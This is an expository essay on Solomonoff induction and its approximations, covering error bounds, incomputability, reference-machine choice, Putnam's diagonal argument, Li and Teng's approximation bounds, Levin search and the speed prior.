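# Approximating Solomonoff induction in machine learning, and how far that is from goal-directed modelling

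## Solomonoff induction and what it would mean to approximate it

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of symbols will continue. It averages the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the symbols seen so far, giving longer programs less weight. Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964. No computer can carry out the method exactly, but machine learning researchers still discuss it because it has a guarantee that no practical method can match. For any sequence generated by a computable process, its predictions approach the correct ones, and their total error is finite. Solomonoff proposed it as a "gold standard" for systems that learn, a proposal that *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) examines with some scepticism. Several recent works describe neural networks as approximations to it, but how informative that description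 is depends on what counts as an approximation.

### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff induction addresses sequence prediction. Binary digits arrive one at a time, and before each digit the predictor must state the probabilities of 0 and 1. Using binary digits is little restriction, since text, pictures and measurements can all be encoded in binary. The data source, which generates the digits, may follow a fixed rule, as a clock does, or involve chance, as a coin toss does.

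A statistician would normally begin with a family of candidate sources, say all coins with some fixed bias. Solomonoff began with all the computable ones. Fix a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program written for it as a string of bits, and call it the reference machine. If |p| is the length of program p in bits, the prior weight of a sequence x is

M(x) = Σ 2^-|p|, summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

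The machine reads its program p bit by bit, and the sum counts p only if the machine has read all of it, so the same program is not counted again with unused bits added to the end. M(x) is the probability that the reference machine's output begins with x when it is fed coin flips in place of a program. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) puts this interpretation to practical use. The preference for simple explanations arises only because shorter programs are more likely to come up by chance. A particular ten-bit program comes up about once in a thousand tries, and a particular twenty-bit program about once in a million.

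After seeing x, the predictor gives the next digit b the probability M(xb) / M(x), where xb is x followed by b. This calculation drops every program whose output has disagreed with the data and rescales the weights of the others, as required by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on evidence.

Programs are deterministic, so it may seem odd that coins have a place here. Suppose that two particular bits at the start of a program instruct the machine to copy the rest of the program to the output. Printing a given x of n digits in this way takes 2 + n bits, and the copying programs therefore contribute 1/4 × 2^-n to M(x). But 2^-n is the probability that a fair coin produces x. The copying programs, taken together, behave exactly like the hypothesis "fair coin" with a weight of 1/4. A similar construction works for every other computable source of random data, and M is therefore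 also a weighted average of all such sources. This average is the universal mixture. (Strictly, it also includes processes that print a few digits and then fall silent for ever, which is why M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to slightly less than M(x).)

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) uses a version in which each source has a weight proportional to 2^-K, where K is the source's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on the reference machine. A single object, such as a string of digits, also has a Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at this measure independently. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, it was only an "auxiliary concept" that Solomonoff used to reach his prior.

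### A case with three hypotheses

An example with three hypotheses shows the arithmetic. Suppose "all ones" has a three-bit program, and so a weight of 1/8, "alternating, starting with 1" has a five-bit program, and so a weight of 1/32, and "fair coin" has the weight of 1/4 from above. These weights do not add up to one because all the other programs are left out, but the prediction rule is a ratio, so rescaling them to add up to one would not change the predictions.

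Before any digit arrives, the three together give a probability of 9/13, about 0.69, that the first digit is a one. If it is, the probability that the second is also a one falls to 2/3, because the alternating program is still consistent with the data and predicts a zero. A one as the second digit eliminates that program. Each further one halves the coin's weight and leaves the weight of "all ones" unchanged. After eight ones, "all ones" still has weight 1/8, while the coin has 1/4 × 1/256 = 1/1024. The posterior probability of "all ones" (its share of the remaining weight) is 128/129, and the probability that the ninth digit is a one is 128/129 plus half of 1/129, or about 0.996.

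If the eight digits had alternated, the alternating program would have had a posterior of only 32/33 by the same calculation. It is two bits longer than "all ones", so it starts with a quarter of the weight. It would need two more alternating digits to reach the posterior that "all ones" has after eight.

### Log loss, compression and the error bound

We can compare predictors by their log loss, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to what happened. The loss is zero if the predictor was certain of the outcome, one bit if it gave the outcome a probability of one half, and about ten bits if it gave one in a thousand. Losses add up over a sequence. In the example above, the probabilities given to the eight outcomes multiply to 129/416, for a total loss of 1.69 bits. A predictor that always answered one half would have lost 8 bits.

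A standard technique called arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a file compressor. An outcome to which the predictor gives probability p takes up about -log2 p bits in the compressed file, which is why log loss is measured in bits and why lower log loss means shorter files. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) use this link in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* to argue that training a network to predict the next symbol across many tasks amounts to training it to compress.

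The guarantee for Solomonoff induction holds because the mixture M includes the true source μ, with a weight of about 2^-K(μ). So for every sequence x, M(x) is at least 2^-K(μ) times the probability that μ gives to x. Taking logarithms shows that, over a sequence of any length, Solomonoff induction loses at most about K(μ) bits more than a predictor that knew μ from the start. This bound does not grow with the sequence's length, so the expected excess loss per symbol shrinks towards zero, as *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) sets out.

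A short further step turns this into a statement about probabilities. At each position, the sum of squared differences between the predicted and the true probabilities is at most ln 2 (about 0.69) times the expected excess log loss there. Adding up over all positions gives Solomonoff's theorem:

total expected squared error ≤ K(μ) ln 2,

with an infinite sum on the left and a constant on the right. Solomonoff proved it in 1978, by the account in *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020).

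For a source with a 1,000-bit description, the total expected squared error is at most 693. A prediction that misses the true probability by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the total (0.01 for each of the two digits), so the expected number of misses at least that large is below about 35,000, or at most a tenth of the predictions in a sequence of 350,000 digits. To be within ε of the true probabilities on all but a fraction δ of the positions, the predictor needs a sequence whose length is of the order of the description length divided by ε²δ. This form of the result appears in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026). If the source is deterministic, the predictor loses at least one bit each time it rates the wrong digit as likelier, and it loses fewer than N bits in total on a sequence from an N-bit program. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore claim that it makes fewer than N errors and none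 after that.

The theorem limits the total error but not when errors occur. A source may print ones for a million digits and then change. The bound is also informative mainly for sequences much longer than the description of their source. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes the theorem as the key result that justifies the method "for long sequences of low complexity". If a source's shortest description runs to billions of bits, the bound allows billions of bits of excess loss. Finally, the theorem assumes that the source is computable, which Sterkenburg points out is an assumption about the world like any other, if a very broad one.

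### Why nobody can compute the sum

Grau-Moya and colleagues list three infinities that are obstacles to computing Solomonoff induction: there are infinitely many programs, a program may run forever, and its output may have no end. The running time is the main obstacle. If a program has printed seven ones and is still working, it may be about to print an eighth, or it may be stuck in a loop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can determine which, so none can determine whether the program belongs in the sum.

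One can still run more programs for longer, and the running total for M(x) will never fall as it approaches its true value. But the prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so it can rise or fall, and one can't tell at any stage how far it is from its true value. Suppose a search has so far found only the coin. After eight ones, the predicted chance of another is 0.5. If the search then finds the three-bit program for "all ones", the prediction jumps to 0.996. If it later finds another three-bit program that prints eight ones, calculates for a billion steps and prints a zero, the prediction drops back to exactly 0.5.

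In a 2009 abstract, included in the collection *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff wrote that the incomputability of Solomonoff induction "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". Sterkenburg replies that anyone who wants a prediction must stop the search at some point. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that no such predictor can have the universal guarantee. The two positions are compatible, because a truncated search may predict very well in practice even if its success needs an explanation other than Solomonoff's theorem.

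### The choice of reference machine

Program lengths depend on the language, so a program that takes three bits on one reference machine may take twenty on another. The invariance theorem is the standard reassurance. Any universal machine can imitate any other using an interpreter, a program of fixed length, so the two values of K for an object never differ by more than a constant.

The constant can be arbitrarily large. If "all ones" takes twenty bits on the reference machine in the eight-ones example, while the coin keeps its weight of 1/4, the posterior of "all ones" is about one in a thousand and the probability of a ninth one is barely above a half. "All ones" now reaches its earlier posterior of 128/129 only after 25 ones instead of eight, so seventeen extra bits of program require seventeen extra observations. The theorem covers only the long run, where this delay hardly matters, but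 for someone who must decide after eight observations, the choice of machine determines the answer.

Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed that a sufficiently poor choice of universal machine makes the error bounds arbitrarily large, a result cited in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026). Sterkenburg observes that the theory justifies every universal machine equally, so an argument for a "natural" one would have to come from outside the theory. Choosing a machine therefore looks very much like choosing the prior assumptions that the theory seemed to make unnecessary.

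### Three things called approximation

**Bounding length and time.** The most literal approach keeps the definition of M but makes its infinite quantities finite. Grau-Moya and colleagues define a version that admits only programs of at most L bits, runs each for at most s steps and ignores output beyond n symbols. This sum is finite and approaches M as the three limits grow, but there are too many candidate programs to run them all. Even a limit of 100 bits, which is short for a program, allows about 2.5 × 10^30 bit strings.

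The forum post *limited agents need approximate induction* gives the hypothetical example of such a predictor running on the largest supercomputer of the day, with fifty years of stock prices as its data. It runs out of time before it finds any useful program that reproduces the prices exactly. The post also explains how the untruncated sum handles imperfect models. A model that gets 10 digits wrong out of 1,000 becomes an exact program once we attach a list of the ten positions, at about 10 bits each. The model and its corrections together are far shorter than a copy of the data, so M gives them a respectable weight. But a search that enumerates programs in order of length must try about 2^100 times as many programs to reach the corrected model as to reach the bare one, so it runs out of time first.

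A commenter in the discussion *approximating solomonoff induction* argues that admitting only programs that halt quickly makes the problem computable but still NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. This is a claim about the worst case, so a cleverer search might still help if the data that people care about are easier.

**Restricting the hypotheses.** A second approach averages exactly over a smaller class of hypotheses instead of all programs. The three-hypothesis example is a small version of this, and context tree weighting is a serious one. It averages over models that predict the next symbol from the last few, and the class has enough structure for a computer to calculate the whole average quickly. The guarantee still holds for members of the class. Sterkenburg proves that, on every sequence, the average loses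 at most -log2 w bits more than a member with weight w. In the example, with the weights scaled to add up to one, this bound is 1.70 bits for "all ones", and the actual excess was 1.69.

There is no such guarantee for sources outside the class. If the ninth digit is a zero, "all ones" is ruled out and only the coin remains. The predictor will then assign probability one half to every digit forever, even if the source repeats "eight ones and a zero" a million times. The universal mixture would learn that pattern within a few repetitions on any reference machine where the pattern has a short program.

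**Imitating the predictions.** The third approach trains a neural network to imitate the mixture's predictions, so it needs no search for programs at prediction time. Grau-Moya and colleagues generate random programs, run them under limits on length and time, and train the network on the outputs with log loss. As Li and Teng explain, a predictor's expected log loss on data drawn from a mixture is the sum of the mixture's entropy, which is the unavoidable loss from the randomness of the data, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the predictor's probabilities match those of the mixture. Training can reduce only the divergence, so a network that reached the minimum would give the mixture's predictions even though nobody had computed the mixture. Its weights would then stay fixed, and it would adapt to each new sequence from the sequence itself, which is called in-context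 learning.

This requires that the network can represent those predictions and that training finds them. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic. A trained network will miss the minimum by some amount, and its average score does not show where the shortfall lies. Li and Teng prove that a small average gap can hide large errors on rare sources.

These meanings are easy to confuse, and Sterkenburg shows that "approximation" can then mean very little. For any computable predictor, one can choose a reference machine and limits on length and time so that the truncated sum contains only that predictor. By that standard, a program that always answers one half approximates Solomonoff induction. The objection is sound, but it can be met by fixing the reference machine and the limits in advance. The claim that a predictor is close to the mixture is then definite, and an experiment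 can refute it. Much of the literature fixes neither, which makes its comparison with Solomonoff induction closer to a metaphor.

### Modelling for a purpose

So far the only aim has been to predict the whole sequence, which few people want. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reasons that good decisions require predictions, predictions typically require models, and models come from past observations by induction. He based an ideal agent called AIXI on this reasoning. The reasoning is correct, but it doesn't specify which predictions a given decision requires. Log loss doesn't determine this either, because it weights every bit of the data equally. A commenter on *limited agents need approximate induction* raises the practical objection that a system that tries to predict all of its observations wastes much of its computation on features that matter little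 to its task.

Someone who wants to bake a loaf by evening in an unfamiliar old oven needs to know how far the temperature on the middle shelf differs from the dial, to within about ten degrees, and whether the back is hotter than the front. She can find out by laying slices of white bread across the shelf for five minutes and seeing which ones brown. A video of the oven would show a flickering lamp, reflections in the glass and drifting steam. She ignores these, but a predictor scored by log loss on the video would mostly be modelling them. If she wanted to sleep in the next room, she would need a different model of the same oven, one that covers the noise of the fan.

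This is goal-directed modelling, also called intentional modelling, which means choosing what to model, in what detail and with which experiments, according to what a goal requires. Part of it fits easily into induction. The forum post *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* proposes dividing the causes of the data into those we want to model and those we want to ignore, and treating the latter as noise with a rough statistical description. Something must still determine that division, which changes with the goal. Choosing experiments, as with the slices of bread, is harder to fit in, because Solomonoff induction works on the sequence it is given and has no way to obtain different data.

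We can therefore ask three questions about any method said to approximate the universal mixture. First, over what range of data sources does it predict well, and does that range extend beyond the sources it was designed or trained for? Second, does more computation widen that range, reduce errors within it, or only lengthen the search? Third, is there a goal that determines what goes into the model and which observations to seek?

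## What an approximate predictor keeps and what it loses

No computable predictor has Solomonoff induction's universal guarantee, however much time and memory it has, so every approximation loses the property that makes the ideal attractive. How much this matters depends on how badly the approximation fails and on which sources. Theorems by Li and Teng quantify the error, which can be very large on a single rare source but is very small on average.

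### Putnam's diagonal argument

Hilary Putnam published the argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who was looking for formal rules that determine how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. According to *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018), Putnam took Carnap's aim to be a "universal learning machine" and set out to prove that none can exist. For any computable predictor, the following steps produce a sequence that defeats it.

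1. Ask the predictor for the probability that the next digit is a one.
2. If the answer is at least one half, write 0. Otherwise write 1.
3. Show the predictor the digit just written and go back to step 1.

The resulting sequence is computable because the predictor is. A program can print it by running the predictor and choosing the digit given the lower probability at each step. The predictor therefore never gives the next digit a probability above one half, so it loses at least one bit on every digit. That is no better than tossing a coin, although the sequence contains no randomness.

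The defeating sequence can be very simple. The earlier predictor has three hypotheses, "all ones", "alternating, starting with 1" and "fair coin". It first assigns probability 9/13 to a one, so step 2 writes 0, which rules out every hypothesis except the coin. From then on the predictor assigns probability one half to a one, and step 2 writes 0 every time, so the diagonal sequence is all zeros. Adding "all zeros" to the list with weight 1/8 doesn't solve the problem, because the new diagonal sequence is 0, 1 and then zeros forever. Whatever we add, the enlarged predictor is still computable and has a diagonal sequence of its own.

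The diagonal argument does not apply to Solomonoff induction because no program can carry out step 1 on it. Its diagonal sequence exists, but no program prints that sequence, so it falls outside the guarantee, which covers only computable sources.

M(x) has computable estimates that only ever rise towards it, but the predictions do not, as Sterkenburg shows with a second diagonal argument. If they did, a program could print ones until the estimate for a further one passed one half, then print a zero and start again. Each run of ones would end, because a sequence that continues with ones for ever is computable, so the predicted probability of a one must eventually rise above one half on it, and the estimate must follow. The program would therefore print infinitely many zeros, each when the predicted probability of a one was above one half. But the printed sequence is computable, so the predictions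 should converge to the symbols actually printed, which is a contradiction.

### How simple are the sequences it fails on?

A predictor's own program plus a few more instructions can generate a diagonal sequence, in which every bit is the opposite of what the predictor predicts. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) concludes that every computable predictor fails completely on some sequence that is at most a constant number of bits more complex than the predictor itself. A predictor that eventually stops making mistakes on every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more.

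Such predictors exist, and they need only slightly more than n bits. Legg's construction stores one number, h, which is how many programs of at most n bits print forever. To predict digit k + 1, the predictor runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 digits, then uses the next digit from one that agrees with the data. Knowing h lets it stop waiting for programs that may be stuck. Writing h down takes about n bits, and no general procedure can find it.

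Legg also proves that one short predictor eventually learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth digit within 2^n steps. The sequences that require a complex predictor therefore take so long to compute that they are unlikely to appear in data. However, the short predictor is too slow to be practical. After 100 digits, it has to run about 2^101 programs for up to 2^101 steps each. A fast predictor fails on the sequence made by running it and outputting the opposite of each prediction, which a computer can generate nearly as fast as the predictor runs.

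No consistent formal system of the usual kind can prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n, once n exceeds a threshold that Legg estimates at roughly 1,000. He infers that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

### What a small gap costs on one source

Putnam's argument shows that an approximation fails somewhere, but it gives no hint of how a predictor that is *nearly* the universal mixture behaves on an ordinary source. This is what Li and Teng work out. Let η be an upper limit, in bits, on the predictor's excess log loss over the mixture, on data drawn from the mixture and added up over the whole sequence. For a source with weight w, they prove that

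total expected squared error ≤ 1.10 × (log2(1/w) + η/w).

In the universal mixture, w is about 2^-K, where K is the source's complexity, so the limit is at most a constant multiple of K + η·2^K. For the exact mixture, the limit has only the K term. With η = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the two terms compare as follows.

| Complexity K of the source (bits) | Limit for the exact mixture, K ln 2 | Extra term for the approximation, η·2^K |
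|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 20 | 13.9 | about 10,500 |
| 30 | 20.8 | about 10.7 million |

For sources of up to about ten bits, the approximation keeps roughly the same guarantee as the ideal predictor. Beyond that, the extra term doubles with every bit, so halving η extends this range by only about one bit. Covering every source of 1,000 bits would require an η of about 10^-298. Better training does improve the guarantee for individual sources, but too slowly to make it useful for any source of realistic complexity.

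The exponential arises because η is an average. Sequences from a source with weight w make up a share w of the data. If a predictor incurs 10,000 extra bits of loss on a source with weight one in a million, its average loss rises by a hundredth of a bit, an increase few evaluations could detect.

Li and Teng construct a predictor that comes close to this bound, which shows that the bound isn't merely pessimistic. They take a source that prints a fixed sequence z, and a beginning y of z to which the mixture gives a small probability q. The new predictor copies the mixture everywhere except at the N positions along z that follow y, where it gives each digit probability one half. Each altered prediction adds at most one bit to the loss, and data from the mixture reach it with probability at most q, so the alterations add at most qN bits to the expected loss. Setting N to η/q, rounded down, keeps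 the predictor within its allowance. But a sequence from the chosen source always passes through all N positions, and each adds 1/2 to the squared error (1/4 for each of the two possible digits).

For q = 2^-20 and η = 0.01, N is 10,485 and the added error is about 5,240. This error can occur when a source prints a string of 20 binary digits that has a probability of 2^-20 or less, and then prints zeros forever. At least one such string exists, because there are 2^20 strings of that length and their probabilities add up to at most one. After that string, the mixture would soon be nearly certain of each further zero, whereas the altered predictor gives a probability of one half about ten thousand times before it recovers.

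This source's complexity is slightly above 20 bits because its program must also specify where the string ends. Li and Teng remove the discrepancy by using strings that encode their own length. The term η·2^K is then correct up to a constant factor for infinitely many sources.

The predictor in this proof is artificial, since it is the incomputable mixture itself except on the altered stretch. The proof shows that a predictor with a low η can still have such a hole, but not whether training a network tends to produce one. Li and Teng say they used AI tools to help develop and draft all their proofs, then checked and revised them. The argument about rare prefixes is short enough to verify by hand.

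### What it costs on average

Averaging over sources in proportion to their weights removes the exponential. The average excess error over the mixture is then at most (ln 2)·η, which is less than 0.007 for η = 0.01.

This follows because, after any history, the mixture's prediction is the mean of the sources' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Moving a prediction a distance d from that mean raises its average squared distance from the sources' predictions by exactly d². So the approximation's average error equals the mixture's average error plus the squared distance between the two predictors, which is at most (ln 2)·η.

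The hole in the previous example shows how both results can hold. It adds 5,240 to the error on a source with a weight of about one in a million, which adds only 0.005 to the average error. A predictor can have a few such holes and still have a small average error, but it can't have one for every source. The bound for single sources doesn't imply this limit, because averaging it gives a term of w × η/w = η for each of infinitely many sources, and these add up to infinity.

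The average result holds for squared error and log loss but fails for squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. If the source is "all ones" with weight 3/4 and "all zeros" with weight 1/4, the best first prediction by that measure is a 0.9 probability of a one, but the mixture predicts 0.75. A small move from 0.75 towards one half raises the average error by an amount of order √η, which is far more than η when η is small.

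Putnam's argument also limits these theorems. A predictor with a finite η over an infinite sequence would have a finite error on every computable source, which no computable predictor can achieve. For any computable predictor, the bounds therefore apply only up to a fixed length, and η grows without limit as the length increases. This growth may be slow. The diagonal sequence by itself adds roughly its own weight to η with each digit, which can be tiny if the predictor has a long description.

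Training on a finite sample can also make the log loss infinite. Suppose the data come from a fair coin and the learner must choose between "always 0" and "1 with probability 1/4". If all m training examples are 0, the learner picks "always 0", and its log loss is infinite at the first 1 that follows. This sample has probability 2^-m, so the expected η is infinite for any m. Squared error stays finite, and Li and Teng prove that the part of it due to the finite sample shrinks exponentially as the number of training sequences grows, though the rate depends on the mixture and the sequence length.

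### When the test differs from the training

Few people want to predict a random sample from the universal mixture. Suppose that no source is more than C times as common in the test as it was in training. Li and Teng prove that the average excess error, compared with an exact mixture made for the test distribution, is at most

ln 2 × (√(log2 C) + √(Cη))²,

which is O(log C + Cη). If the test matches the training, C is 1 and the result for the average returns. If the test consists of a single source, C is 1/w and we are back at η/w.

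Most practical cases lie in between. If a family of tasks together has a thousandth of the training weight, then C is 1,000 for a test on that family alone, and with η = 0.01 the bound is about 28. C depends only on the family's total weight, so the bound is the same whether the family contains ten sources or a million. A predictor can therefore be poor on each rare task and still have a useful guarantee for a large group of them.

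The designer can also change the weights. If a tenth of the training data comes from the important family and the predictor again reaches η = 0.01, the bound for that family falls from 28 to about 3.2, but the guarantee on the original distribution weakens from 0.007 to about 0.17. The calculation assumes that the network reaches the same η on the new mixture, which training may not achieve. The same trade-off applies to fine-tuning, which is further training on a target task, when the developer mixes in some of the original data. Li and Teng regard this trade-off as support for a suggestion by Grau-Moya and colleagues to combine the output of random programs with real data.

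Another remedy is to penalise the square of a sequence's log loss instead of the loss itself, which gives large losses on rare sequences more weight in training. Li and Teng show that this replaces η/w with its square root (with η now measuring the gap in the new objective) and adds a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

The same theorem covers a change of reference machine. If program lengths on two machines differ by at most c bits, the weights of a source differ by a factor of at most 4^c, with up to 2^c from the lengths and up to another 2^c from rescaling the weights to add up to one. A predictor trained for one machine and tested on the other has an average excess of O(c + 4^c·η). For the exact mixture, η is zero and only the O(c) term remains. With η = 0.01 and c = 10, the second term is again about 10,500, and ten bits is very short for an interpreter. The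 usual guarantee that changing machines adds only a constant is therefore much weaker for approximations, where the constant is exponential in c.

### Whether the advice to approximate has content

Some writers on machine learning argue that Solomonoff induction is the ideal way to learn from data, so any learning method can succeed only to the extent that it approximates it. One version of the argument reaches neural networks by replacing the programs in Solomonoff induction with logic circuits, making the circuits continuous so that a slight change in a connection has a slight effect, and searching for good circuits through small improvements. Critics reply that some theories of learning give guarantees without any prior over hypotheses. They also object that "approximates" has no meaning without a specified measure of closeness.

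Li and Teng's η is such a measure, and under it the claim is false. A program that predicts the tides in one harbour very accurately, and gives every digit of anything else a probability of one half, works but has an enormous η. The claim becomes true if we let the reference machine vary, but then it is true of every computable predictor, good or bad. Sterkenburg made this objection to calling machine learning an approximation of Solomonoff induction.

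Sterkenburg also considers the claim as advice that researchers *should* try to approximate the ideal, and he finds this advice very weak. The theory justifies every reference machine equally, so it doesn't single out a mixture to approximate. Any computable approximation loses the universal guarantee, so we can't use that guarantee to judge which approximations are better after a finite amount of data. In his view, little remains beyond the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. A preference for simplicity adds nothing definite, since any predictor corresponds to some measure of description length and favours whatever is short by that measure. He would rather researchers examined the inductive bias of their methods, meaning the assumptions that make a method succeed on some data and fail on other data.

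Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that two standard defences of Solomonoff prediction are incompatible. Defenders answer the objection that predictions depend on the reference machine by saying that the predictions of different machines converge as data accumulate. They also say that, although nobody can compute the predictions, we can compute approximations.

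The exact mixtures for two machines almost surely converge because neither gives probability zero to anything that has a positive probability under the other. Computable predictors have no such guarantee, since each gives probability zero to its own diagonal sequence, which may have a positive probability under another predictor. The small examples above already show this kind of disagreement. After ten zeros, the predictor with three hypotheses gives the next zero a probability of 0.5, while the one that also includes "all zeros" gives it 0.999, and their predictions won't converge however many more zeros follow. Neth points out that if we accepted only approximations that agree on what has probability zero, they would all rule out the same computable sequences in advance, an assumption that Solomonoff's theory was meant to avoid.

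An anonymous referee suggested treating the exact mixture as an agent's real probabilities and the approximations as mere tools for calculating them. Neth grants that this would escape the dilemma, but he doubts that a person or a machine can have incomputable probabilities, since any physical agent plausibly represents and acts on computable ones. This reply is the least secure part of his case because it depends on what it means for an agent to have a prior, a question he says he cannot fully discuss.

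Li and Teng's average result partly answers both objections. Neth's dilemma concerns the infinite limit, whereas this result applies over a fixed length. If two approximations are each within η of the same mixture, the total expected squared difference between their predictions on data from that mixture is at most 4 ln 2 × η, or 0.028 for η = 0.01. The choice between two good approximations to one mixture is therefore nearly harmless on average, unlike the choice between two reference machines, because of the factor 4^c.

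Despite Sterkenburg's complaint, the advice to approximate has some content. Once the machine is fixed, a lower η means a better guarantee after a finite amount of data. We can also tell which of two predictors is closer to the mixture without knowing η for either, since the difference between their expected log losses on the same data equals the difference between their values of η. But the proof doesn't require the mixture to be universal. It works for any countable collection of sources with any positive weights, so it supports approximating a mixture of biased coins just as well. It also doesn't show which mixture suits the data people care about. For a task that is rare under the universal prior, the useful guarantee comes from the share of training data a designer gives it. By choosing that share, the designer chooses an inductive bias, as Sterkenburg recommends.

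## Searching through programs directly

Li and Teng's guarantees hold for any predictor close to the universal mixture, whatever its design. The most literal design searches through the programs in Solomonoff's sum until it finds some that reproduce the data, then uses those to predict. But a search that ran each program to the end before starting the next would get stuck on the first one that loops forever. In 1973, Leonid Levin published a search method that avoids this problem.

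### Levin search

Levin's method gives shorter programs more running time. In phase k, it runs every program p of at most k bits for 2^(k-|p|) steps, so each extra bit halves a program's time and each new phase doubles it. The search ends when a program passes a test. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* presents the task as inverting a function, or finding an input that yields a given output. For prediction, the input is a program, the function runs it, and the output is the data seen so far.

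Suppose the three-bit program for "all ones" needs 40 steps to print eight ones. It gets only 32 steps in phase 8, but it gets 64 in phase 9 and succeeds. A five-bit program stuck in an infinite loop gets only 16 steps in phase 9, so it can't stall the search.

The cost is easy to derive if no program is the beginning of a longer one, because the weights 2^-|p| then add up to at most one. Phase k takes at most 2^k steps in total, and all the phases up to k together take fewer than 2^(k+1). If p needs t steps, it succeeds in the first phase that gives it at least t, and for that phase 2^k is less than 2t·2^|p|. The whole search therefore takes fewer than

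4t·2^|p| steps.

In the example this limit is 1,280, and the nine phases take fewer than 1,024. Solomonoff's *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI* gives the limit with a 2 in place of the 4, which covers only the last phase.

The search time is proportional to the program's running time t, but it doubles with every extra bit of program length |p|, so doubling the computation extends the search by about one bit. The following times assume that the search takes t·2^|p| steps, that the program runs for 1,000 steps, and that the computer performs 10^18 steps a second.

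| Length of the program | Time to find it |
|---|---|
| 40 bits | about a millisecond |
| 60 bits | about 20 minutes |
| 80 bits | about 38 years |
| 100 bits | about 40 million years |

A computer a million times faster would add only 20 bits to each row. Sixty bits is less than eight characters of ordinary text. In *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, Özkural (2011) considers a source with a 400-bit description. The search would take about 2^400 times as long as running the solution, which he calls impossible in the observed universe.

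In the comments on *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a reader called gjm notes that a chess machine that looks only a few moves ahead by brute force plays badly but still beats some beginners. He argues that a truncated Solomonoff predictor has no such useful small version, even with the whole observable universe as its computer. Another reader offers the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences as a counterexample, since it continues many number sequences from a short description. But people compiled that encyclopedia, so it is better evidence for the value of a stock of known programs than for the value of blind search.

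Levin search is at most a constant factor slower than any program that solves every problem of a certain kind and checks its answers. If that program is *a* bits long, the factor is at most 4·2^*a*, however large the problem, because the program is itself one of the candidates that Levin search tries. For a program of only 1,000 bits, this bound is above 10^301.

Levin search also ranks programs differently from Solomonoff induction. It reaches programs roughly in order of |p| + log2 t, and the smallest such sum among programs that output a string is the string's Levin complexity, Kt. A program can be ten bits longer than another and still come first if it is more than about a thousand times as fast. The search stops at its first success, though Özkural suggests continuing because a more probable program may need more time.

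### Making slow programs improbable

A search of this kind does not show how much weight belongs to the programs still running. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior removes that uncertainty by making slow programs improbable. In *The New AI*, he bases it on the postulate that the total prior probability of everything that takes more than t steps to compute is at most proportional to 1/t.

The prior is the output distribution of a random procedure, GUESS. It tosses a coin until it lands heads and sets a time limit of 2^i steps, where i is the number of tosses. It then runs the reference machine on coin flips, as in the definition of M, but halves the limit whenever the machine reads another bit. A run can last more than t steps only if 2^i exceeds t, which has a probability below 2/t. A program p that prints the data in t steps gets a weight of about 2^(-2|p|)/t. Its length |p| counts twice because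 the coin flips must match the program's bits and each bit read halves the time limit.

In the earlier example, discovering a program that prints a zero after a billion steps cut the probability of a ninth one to 0.5. The speed prior gives that zero less than about a ten-millionth of the weight it gives a ninth one printed by an "all ones" program in 50 steps, so discovering the slower program barely changes that probability.

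Long runs have so little total weight that a program can compute the predictions to any chosen accuracy and detect when it has reached it. Schmidhuber shows that the resulting predictor does nearly as well as the true source if the speed prior dominates the source, meaning that the prior gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the source's probability. This assumes more about the world than Solomonoff's method does, because it also limits how long the source's calculations are likely to take.

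Guaranteeing this accuracy takes a great deal of computation. If one program p, which runs for t steps, accounts for most of the weight, limiting the influence of unfinished programs to a fraction ε takes about t·2^(2|p|)/ε steps. With ε = 0.01, a 40-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps would require nearly 4,000 years on the computer in the table. Levin search finds the same program in about a millisecond, but doesn't guarantee anything about what other programs might turn up.

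### Running every small machine in advance

Another way to save time is to do the search once and store the results. Hector Zenil and colleagues did this for small Turing machines, which read and write symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. A machine with five states and two symbols has ten rules. Each rule writes one of the two symbols, then either halts or moves in one of two directions and enters one of the five states, which gives 22 possible forms. So there are 22^10, or about 27 trillion, such machines.

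The researchers ran these machines up to a step limit, using shortcuts to avoid duplicate work, and counted the outputs of those that halted. A string's share of the outputs estimates the probability that a random program prints it, and the negative logarithm of that share estimates the string's Kolmogorov complexity. The resulting table ranks strings of up to about a dozen digits, which are too short for ordinary file compressors to rank sensibly.

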